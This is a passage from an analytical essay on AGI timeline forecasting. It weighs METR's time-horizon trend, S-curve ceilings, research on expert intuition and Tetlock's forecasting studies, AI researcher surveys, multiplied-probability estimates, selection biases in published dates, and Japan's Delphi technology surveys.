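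A blogger's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that uncertainty in the human times affects the rate less than the horizons themselves. Allowing for it changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the formula, a shift that large moves the date by about five months at a four-month doubling time, so for distant thresholds it is more important to get the rate right.

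But the rate depends on which years a forecaster counts and which tasks METR includes. METR's January update cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks, though METR had also changed its testing software and fitted the trend to fewer models. The scale may also be uneven. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed that easy stretch after GPT-4, which probably inflates the growth rate since 2023. But the easy stretch can't explain the rapid doubling in 2026, when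 horizons were already many hours long.

A larger doubt is whether the trend tracks the right quantity. METR's original tasks all involved software engineering or research, a limitation it acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon for Mythos at about 4 hours at 80% success. That is two doublings below its 16-hour horizon at 50% success, or eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

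Naam, a technology writer, finds a much wider gap in the work that AI companies give their own agents. He puts the 80% horizon on those tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolated benchmark scores would put the horizon at 33 times the OpenAI figure. If that ratio stayed fixed, it would delay any date by five doublings, or about 20 months. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, in which case the benchmark's doubling time is wrong for real work.

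OpenAI's figures only partly support Naam. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. But by Naam's reading, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Because the growth rate depends on the success rate required, a forecaster has to choose the success rate first.

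### When the curve bends

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but many technologies follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off towards a ceiling. The early part of an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential. On the standard version, the logistic curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the pure exponential. If the ceiling for the time horizon were 160 hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon would be 25% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect when the interval runs from 5 hours to 66.

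A ceiling has little effect on the date unless it is close to the threshold. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches a work year in July 2028 with no ceiling and in April 2029 with a ceiling of 2,500 hours. With a ceiling of 1,900 hours, it never reaches a work year. The forecaster can't use the past data to distinguish these cases, and so has to ask what is driving the growth and whether that can continue.

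*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord doubts that a trend can produce a date. AI companies increased their computing power partly by spending more and by taking over chip capacity that had served other purposes. They can't keep multiplying their budgets at the same rate, and new chip factories take years to build. Human writing to train on is also running short, since each year's new books and papers add little to the existing stock.

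*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January update, describes a more specific limit. It attributes the recent rate, about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. As long as this training uses a small share of a company's computing power, the company can expand it much faster than its total computing power. But a company can make the fiftyfold increase from 1% of the total to 50% only once. The post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, and METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

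Growth might also speed up if AI helps build better AI. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a pattern the AI Futures Project has given weight to. If the first doubling starts in March 2026 and takes four months, the work-year date moves from July 2028 to December 2027, and the century-of-work date moves from September 2030 to September 2028. The formula gives an infinite horizon by July 2029, so it can only describe growth before then.

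Some evidence suggests that progress is accelerating. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two explanations lead to different dates, because a company can become unable to increase its spending long before it runs out of AI assistance.

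### A threshold nobody knows

Every date in the table is an estimate of when AI will reach a given task length. To turn one into a date for AGI, a forecaster needs to know which task length corresponds to AGI, and Ord objects that no one knows this. In 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, METR's trend could extrapolate perfectly without settling when AGI will arrive. AI systems keep going from poor scores on a test to nearly perfect ones, and after that there may be one or even ten more layers of ability to master.

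One might reply that exponential growth makes the exact threshold unimportant. If the doubling time is four months, the trend reaches a threshold ten times higher only 13 months later, and it goes from a month of work to a century of work in less than three and a half years. Someone who is sure that AGI lies somewhere in that range, and that the growth will last, can expect AGI by the early 2030s even if they are very unsure about the threshold.

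The reply fails if AGI requires something that longer tasks of the same kind don't measure. An early critique, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, argued in 2025 that METR's results were weak evidence about AGI, despite headlines about five years. METR's November tests partly support this objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this sort of work. On evaluation design, newer models get grades of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. But two grades are too few to estimate a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such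 tasks to remain hard to establish.

Ord compares this with mathematics. He says that until the twentieth century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took over that work, and software later took over much of the algebra. Someone in 1900 who measured the speed of calculating machines could have forecast quite well when they would calculate faster than any human. But that date would have been wrong by at least several decades as a forecast for automating mathematics, because calculation speed doesn't measure progress in choosing questions or inventing theories.

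## When can intuition about dates be trusted?

When no measurement tracks the ability that matters, people often rely on the judgement of those who know the field best. A researcher with thirty years in a laboratory may feel that a machine is about ten years away without being able to explain why. Intuitions like this are very reliable in some occupations and almost worthless in others.

### Regular surroundings and good feedback

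Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to find out when intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree on many issues but mostly agreed. Both regard intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. In one study they cite, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

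Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Poker meets both conditions despite the luck involved, because a good player's bets pay off over many hands. Stock picking fails the first condition, because a stock's price should already reflect any public information that could predict how it will change.

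Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of his lists. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the norm among professionals.

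Forecasts of when an unprecedented technology will arrive almost completely fail the feedback condition. A chess player learns the result of a game within hours, but someone who names a date twenty years away has to wait that long to learn whether it was right. A researcher who made one twenty-year forecast every year of a forty-year career would retire knowing the outcome of only half of them, and if they all concerned the same technology, those outcomes would amount to a single lesson.

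Regularity depends on what is being dated. The costs of many technologies fall regularly enough that Farmer and Lafond could measure how quickly forecasts of them become inaccurate. But the first working example of a technology arrives only once, and nobody knows which signs come shortly before human-level AI. An AI researcher's expertise is therefore probably fractionated. Someone who has run hundreds of experiments may have good intuition about whether the next one will work, but none about the decade in which machines will match people.

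Forecasters can't judge whether their intuition about a date is reliable by how sure they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain. He and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well the information fits together, even when the information is poor. Someone who writes a detailed story about how a technology will arrive makes the parts fit together, so the story can make a date feel better supported than it is.

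### How far ahead experts can see

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, carried out the best-known test of expert forecasts. From the mid-1980s to 2003 he collected about 82,000 probability judgements from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He usually offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the average expert did roughly as well as someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain failed to happen. Specialists were hardly better in their own subject than well-informed outsiders. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially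 on long-range questions in their own field.

Tetlock says in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, that the experts' accuracy also fell with distance, declining towards chance at about five years. In a later tournament with regular scoring, which an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, most of which resolved within a year. The best 2% of Tetlock's volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than his other volunteers were about events 100 days away. The superforecasters had the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein say reliable intuition requires.

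In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, that looked as far as 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders. Kahneman and Klein therefore go too far when they take Tetlock's first study to mean that long-range political forecasting is "simply impossible" because history is too complex. A weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can learn to recognise, so some technological dates may also be more predictable than most political events. But forecasters in 1988 could learn from several existing nuclear powers, while a forecaster of human-level AI has no earlier cases.

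### Changing the question changes the date

If researchers had a settled probability distribution in mind, the wording of a question would make little difference to their answers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has been testing this since 2016 by asking people who publish at leading AI conferences similar questions in different words. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest round, which 2,778 researchers answered in late 2023.

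One survey question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another concerned "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore how quickly anyone would adopt it. Averaging the curves fitted to each respondent's answers gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

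The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet a similar gap has appeared in every round that asked both questions. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round, from December 2024. The dates for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

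| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have counted adoption despite the instructions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest cases first could easily have pushed their dates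 later. The jobs they named as among the last to go were most often computer and mathematical ones, the kind they knew best.

A second experiment in the same survey kept the event the same and changed how the question was asked. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each would apply. The other half received three spans of time, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the chance of the event happening by then. Both methods take points from the same curve, so they should produce about the same median date. For machines that can do every task, people who supplied the years gave a median of 17 years, or about 2040. People who supplied the probabilities gave 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

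This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date since the 2022 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found the same effect in a separate 2019 survey and left its cause for future research. One possible cause is that the listed years influence people's answers. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may take 20 to be a moderate span and give it a moderate probability.

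*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. It also shows that experts can differ widely on a fairly precise question. When experts were asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

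The surveys are still useful for measuring change. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022, so the researchers had come to expect faster progress. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, most of which they expected within about a decade, their dates moved earlier by only one year on average, while the date for all occupations moved earlier by 48 years. Researchers see evidence about the narrow tasks every few months, so their dates for those tasks are probably based more on experience.

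### Two errors and their directions

Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect a project to go as planned even when they know that similar projects overran. In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55 or 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

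The planning fallacy pushes dates earlier when people forecast their own work, as the founder of a fusion company or the head of an AI laboratory does. It may not affect outsiders in the same way. Buehler and his colleagues found that people did not underestimate how long other people's tasks would take, partly because they paid more attention to past delays. A critic predicting when a rival's product will arrive is therefore less prone to this error than its developer, though the critic can make other errors.

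Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just considered. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question.

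Anchoring can make a date too early or too late. Someone asked whether human-level AI will arrive before 2030 will probably give an earlier date than someone asked about 2100. A well-known forecast can anchor everyone who has heard it, in which case agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters can also anchor on their own previous dates and respond more slowly to news. Researchers have to look at actual forecasts, such as a collection of 95 dates for AI, to find out which way these errors push dates in practice.

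### Judgement inside a model

A forecaster can try to avoid these problems by building a model, but still has to choose its inputs. Cotra had to decide how much weight each biological anchor deserved, and Davidson had to pick a chance of success for the first year of research.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) takes a third approach: it lists everything that must happen and multiplies the chances. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at a drug company, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had trained in semiconductor physics. They set a high threshold, counting only AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that people have already deployed at scale.

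| Step required by 2043 | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
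| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is only 0.4%, even though no single step looks hopeless. Because the chances are multiplied, small errors in the same direction change the answer a lot. Ten steps with a 60% chance each give 0.6%, while ten at 80% give about 11% and ten at 90% give about 35%. To reach even odds, each step needs a chance of about 93%. Halving the chance of failure at every step in the table, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 16% chance becomes 58%, raises the result from 0.4% to 12%.

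Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name two ways it could be unfair.

One mistake is to ignore the links between steps. Suppose a technology requires ten steps, and the world is equally likely to be favourable, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or unfavourable, with a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, almost thirty times the 0.6% obtained by treating the steps as independent and multiplying their chances. Each success is evidence that the world is favourable, so the chance of success at the next step should rise to 75% after the first success and 84% after the second, and continue towards 90%.

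Another mistake is to overlook alternative routes. If each step has a 60% chance by one route and an independent 60% chance by another, at least one route works 84% of the time, and ten independent steps of this kind all succeed about 17% of the time. Someone who lists only the ways to succeed can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance of success, since ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works.

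In their defence, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they described the steps broadly enough to cover many routes and estimated each chance assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They expected chip factories and power stations to be built much faster in a world on its way to AGI than they otherwise would be. But they thought regulation and war would also become more likely, because governments and rivals would feel threatened. Links between steps can therefore lower the overall probability as well as raise it.

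This defence of the arithmetic is sound, since multiplying properly conditional probabilities gives the right answer, but it doesn't show that the probabilities themselves are right. Estimating them requires imagining a world in which several difficult things have already gone well, and adjusting far enough for it. This is hard to do, and nobody has practised it with feedback for AGI.

The 16% for running costs is the most influential judgement in the table; without it, the result would be 2.5%. The 16% depends partly on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least ten thousand times Kurzweil's figure and a million times Moravec's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for a wide range around their estimate, but they calculate that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. With Kurzweil's figure, most or all of that gap would disappear.

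The 95% chance of avoiding a delay from an economic depression has a better basis. They assume that a severe depression happens about once every 200 years and would have an even chance of delaying AGI past 2043, which gives a 5% risk over twenty years. Anyone can check the first assumption against economic history, but removing this step would barely change the answer. Their explanations for the algorithms and faster learning steps both begin "Hard to say," and those two steps together cut the chance to 24%.

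## Do people who name dates lean early?

Critics often claim that people choose dates that suit them, such as a year near enough to be exciting or one they can expect to live to see. "Leaning early" can mean that the event arrives later than forecast, which nobody can establish until it happens. It can also mean that the dates the public hears are earlier than those we would get by asking everyone who is equally informed. Researchers can look for the second bias before the technology exists, and have mostly done so with forecasts of human-level AI.

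### A date within the speaker's lifetime

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk, she gathered public forecasts of when this would be possible and compared them with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched for every forecaster. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

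Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned Maes's observation into a general law. He named it after her and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope in forecasts of other technologies. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, defines the point as the latest date at which a forecast can come true within the forecaster's lifetime. The Maes–Garreau law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology" fall by that date.

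Kelly admitted that he had not researched many other predictions to confirm the law. His evidence was a collection of dates for the Singularity, half of which fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. Half the forecasts failed this test even though it is generous, since a 45-year-old would pass it with any date in the next 55 years.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, used more data. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave usable dates for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Of those 55 dates, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over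 fifty years, about the same share would fall in that range by chance.

That result counts against the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them, as Maes's colleagues seemed to. It doesn't refute Kelly's broader law, because a 40-year-old who expects AI in 20 years fits the law even though the date isn't near the end of their life. A better test is whether older people name shorter waits, as they should if their remaining years influence the date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes an edited version of the same collection, reports almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). With at most 65 forecasts, a weak relationship could go undetected, but a strong one is unlikely. Most dates may well fall within the forecaster's lifetime because people of all ages tend to name dates a few decades away.

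### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 95 dates, 34 were 16 to 25 years away. One explanation they discuss is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too distant to embarrass them during their present career.

To compare the forecasts, Armstrong had to reduce each one to a single year. *AI timeline prediction data* explains that he took the midpoint of any range and made judgement calls about phrases such as "within thirty years". This can change a forecast's meaning considerably. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", which the midpoint rule turns into 252 years. AI Impacts points out that the same rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much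 the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole collection with the 15 forecasts that had already failed, and found similar waits in both. They took this as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But a forecast could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. A forecast made in 1970 could be in the failed group if it said "20 years" but not if it said "60 years". The failed forecasts were therefore bound to have fairly short waits, however well forecasters reason.

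For the saying that AI is always twenty years away to be true, the typical wait must also stay the same over time. In AI Impacts' version of the collection, forecasts from before and after 2000 have similar waits, but most of them were made within twenty years of one another. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found only three individual forecasts in the collection from between 1971 and 1992, so there is almost no evidence about what people were predicting during those two decades.

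### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and concluded that expertise added nothing. They reached this finding by misreading their own spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. It had columns for how each forecaster reached a date, including one labelled "expert authority", which seems to mean that the forecast relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons.

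Armstrong and Sotala had counted the 62 forecasts marked "expert authority" as expert and the other 33 as non-expert. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and a layperson who deferred to experts counted as an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil, Brooks and two others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, which removes their comparison of experts with non-experts. The cluster around twenty years remains because it doesn't depend on how anyone labelled the forecasters.

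Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecaster's field, using AI Impacts' categories. "AGI researchers" work specifically on general intelligence, and "AI researchers" are the rest of the field.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
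| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ in the direction one would expect if enthusiasm affected their dates, but Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, which would make the 13% for "others" a single forecast. The contrast between AGI researchers and AI researchers is slightly better supported, because AI Impacts also finds an 18-year gap between their median dates in forecasts made since 2000. That gap is based on only 13 forecasts from AGI researchers and 16 from AI researchers.

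### Who enters the field and who speaks

Public dates could lean early even if every forecaster were honest. Someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years has more reason to go into AI research than someone who expects it in 100. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers therefore start out more optimistic than equally informed people outside the field, and that AGI researchers are more optimistic still.

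People who expect a technology early also have more reason to say so. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that someone who thinks AI is ten years away is likely to worry about its effects and write about them, and that publishers prefer alarming or surprising claims. Very late dates can also be surprising, but only early ones make the subject urgent.

The two kinds of selection compound. Suppose informed people are evenly split between expecting a technology in 20 years and expecting it in 60. If those who expect it in 20 are three times as likely to enter the field, they make up 75% of it. If they are then three times as likely as their colleagues to publish a date, 90% of the published dates will be the early one, even though only half of informed people expect it.

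The way people collect forecasts can skew them further toward early dates. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer will pass as human in conversation by 2029. MIRI's original collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't name a year of arrival. A list of dates would also leave out Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. Muehlhauser takes this as evidence that Shannon did not expect human-level AI within a few decades.

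Muehlhauser also finds that the collection draws on a narrow circle of people. About 70% of the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Searchers with contacts elsewhere might have found quite different dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so there were certainly more to find. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a later review of AI forecasts, describes a similar difficulty. Its first list of well-known people leaned so heavily towards early dates that its writer sought out the views of Robin Hanson, an economist who is sceptical of such dates.

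Surveys should suffer less from selection among speakers, because answering one takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people often agree to take part before they see the question about dates. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements from similar groups. Three surveys had median dates that were later than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and one had a median two years earlier. The other three fell within the range of the comparable statements. If those three are counted as no difference, the surveys were later by less than six years on average, and the 23-year gap accounts for over half of that.

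AI Impacts estimates that forecasts skew early by less than a decade because people who expect AI sooner are more likely to name a date. The estimate is rough, and a survey's wording can shift answers by more. Still, the direction is plausible, and a bias this small can't explain why some people expect AI in 20 years and others in 100.

Selection into the field is harder to measure, because surveys of AI researchers reach only people who have already entered it. AI Impacts suggests the effect could amount to decades, based on differences between the dates given by AGI researchers, AI researchers and everyone else. But those differences may partly reflect knowledge. If AGI researchers have seen evidence that others have missed, their earlier dates are a reason to expect AI sooner, and correcting for their optimism would discard that evidence. The gap between the groups is therefore closer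 to an upper limit on the bias than to an estimate of it.

### What researchers expected in 1972

The founders of AI have a reputation for having expected human-level machines within a generation, largely because a few of them said so in public. A 1972 poll helps check whether their colleagues agreed. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results in 1973, and Sotala gives the counts in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*.

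| Years until adult human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

In Michie's 1972 poll, 46 of the 63 people who answered chose 50 years or more. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than the median in almost any survey over the following four decades. The poll also had far more respondents than there are early public forecasts. MIRI's collection contains only 11 other predictions from before 1980, and the six that AI Impacts analysed all gave waits shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. Public statements alone would therefore give a misleading picture of what the field believed in 1972.

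AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie hardly described how the poll was done, and that it isn't clear whether he ran it himself. Respondents had only a few options, so someone who expected AI in 35 years might have chosen either 20 or 50. Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were.

The poll's timing matters more, because by 1972 researchers had been trying for 16 years. Muehlhauser concludes from several histories that most of them had begun to see how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s, so the poll can't show what they expected in 1958. Optimism may have been widespread early on and then faded, or it may always have been limited mainly to those who voiced it. Muehlhauser leans towards thinking that some but not all of the first AI researchers expected success within a couple of decades, and notes that most early papers didn't indicate how fast their writers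 expected progress to be.

Even dates later than the famous ones could be too early. The 50-year answers pointed to 2022, so 37 of the 63 respondents (59%) now appear to have been too optimistic, unless one counts existing systems as human-level or allows for how coarse the answer options were.

### Reasons to name a late date

Some incentives favour late dates. A researcher who names an early year and misses it may be reminded of the mistake for the rest of their career, while one who says "not this century" will probably never have to answer for it. Caution also makes researchers look serious in a field already embarrassed by past exaggeration. At a panel discussion in 1984, during a boom in commercial AI, senior AI researchers warned their colleagues not to repeat the exaggerations of earlier decades. Drew McDermott, who chaired it, said that disappointment could bring on an "AI Winter"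 and urged the field to discipline itself. A researcher who took that advice might have kept an early date private, or added some years to it before announcing it.

A late date can also put off awkward questions. In June 1972, Michie and nine others from machine intelligence research and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the threats that human-level machines might pose. They said it was too early to speculate about their work's effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the episode, argues that this was disingenuous and that threats to their funding were part of the motive. The argument covers the ten people at the meeting, not the 67 in the poll, but researchers in the same field that year could have felt the same pressure.

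Fear for funding can just as easily push dates earlier. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who led AI research at MIT, told *Fortune* that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The same researcher may have reason to tell a funder that success is near, to win money for a project, and to tell a regulator that it is far off, to avoid restrictions.

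## How accurate have technology forecasts been?

People have reasons to name dates that are too early or too late. To find out which error is more common, researchers have to score forecasts whose dates have passed. Few have done this for large collections of technology forecasts, and the success rates they report range from 14% to 89%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies count as a success.

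### Japan's surveys

Japan has surveyed experts roughly every five years since 1971 about the next thirty years of science and technology. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. The published date for each topic, such as the development of an HIV vaccine, is the median of the years the experts give in the final round. The first five surveys, from 1971 to 1992, covered a total of 4,320 topics, and each drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 responses.

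In 2009, twelve expert panels classed each of these topics as fully realised, partly realised or unrealised, and found about 70% realised at least in part (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The share of fully realised topics grows over time, but the unrealised 30% hardly shrinks. NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, considers those topics unlikely to come about even over a longer period, or likely to turn into something different (*Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society*, 2010).

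The panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a topic was realised. A topic predicted for 1985 but realised in 2005 counts the same as one realised on time. The 70% therefore measures how well experts predicted what would happen, regardless of when.

Far fewer topics are fully realised when checked only about 20 years after the survey. The table uses figures from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, which also sorted the topics by how soon the experts had expected them.

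| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Unrealised | Topics expected relatively soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, attributes the fall from 28% to 10% to a change in the topics rather than a decline in skill, but the change is too small to account for the fall. Later surveys contained more topics about explaining a phenomenon and more about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on society as well as engineering and which panels often class as partly realised. Together, these two kinds rose from 20% of topics in the first survey to 33% in the fifth. Even if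 no topic of either kind ever counted as fully realised, that increase would lower the rate only from 28% to about 23%.

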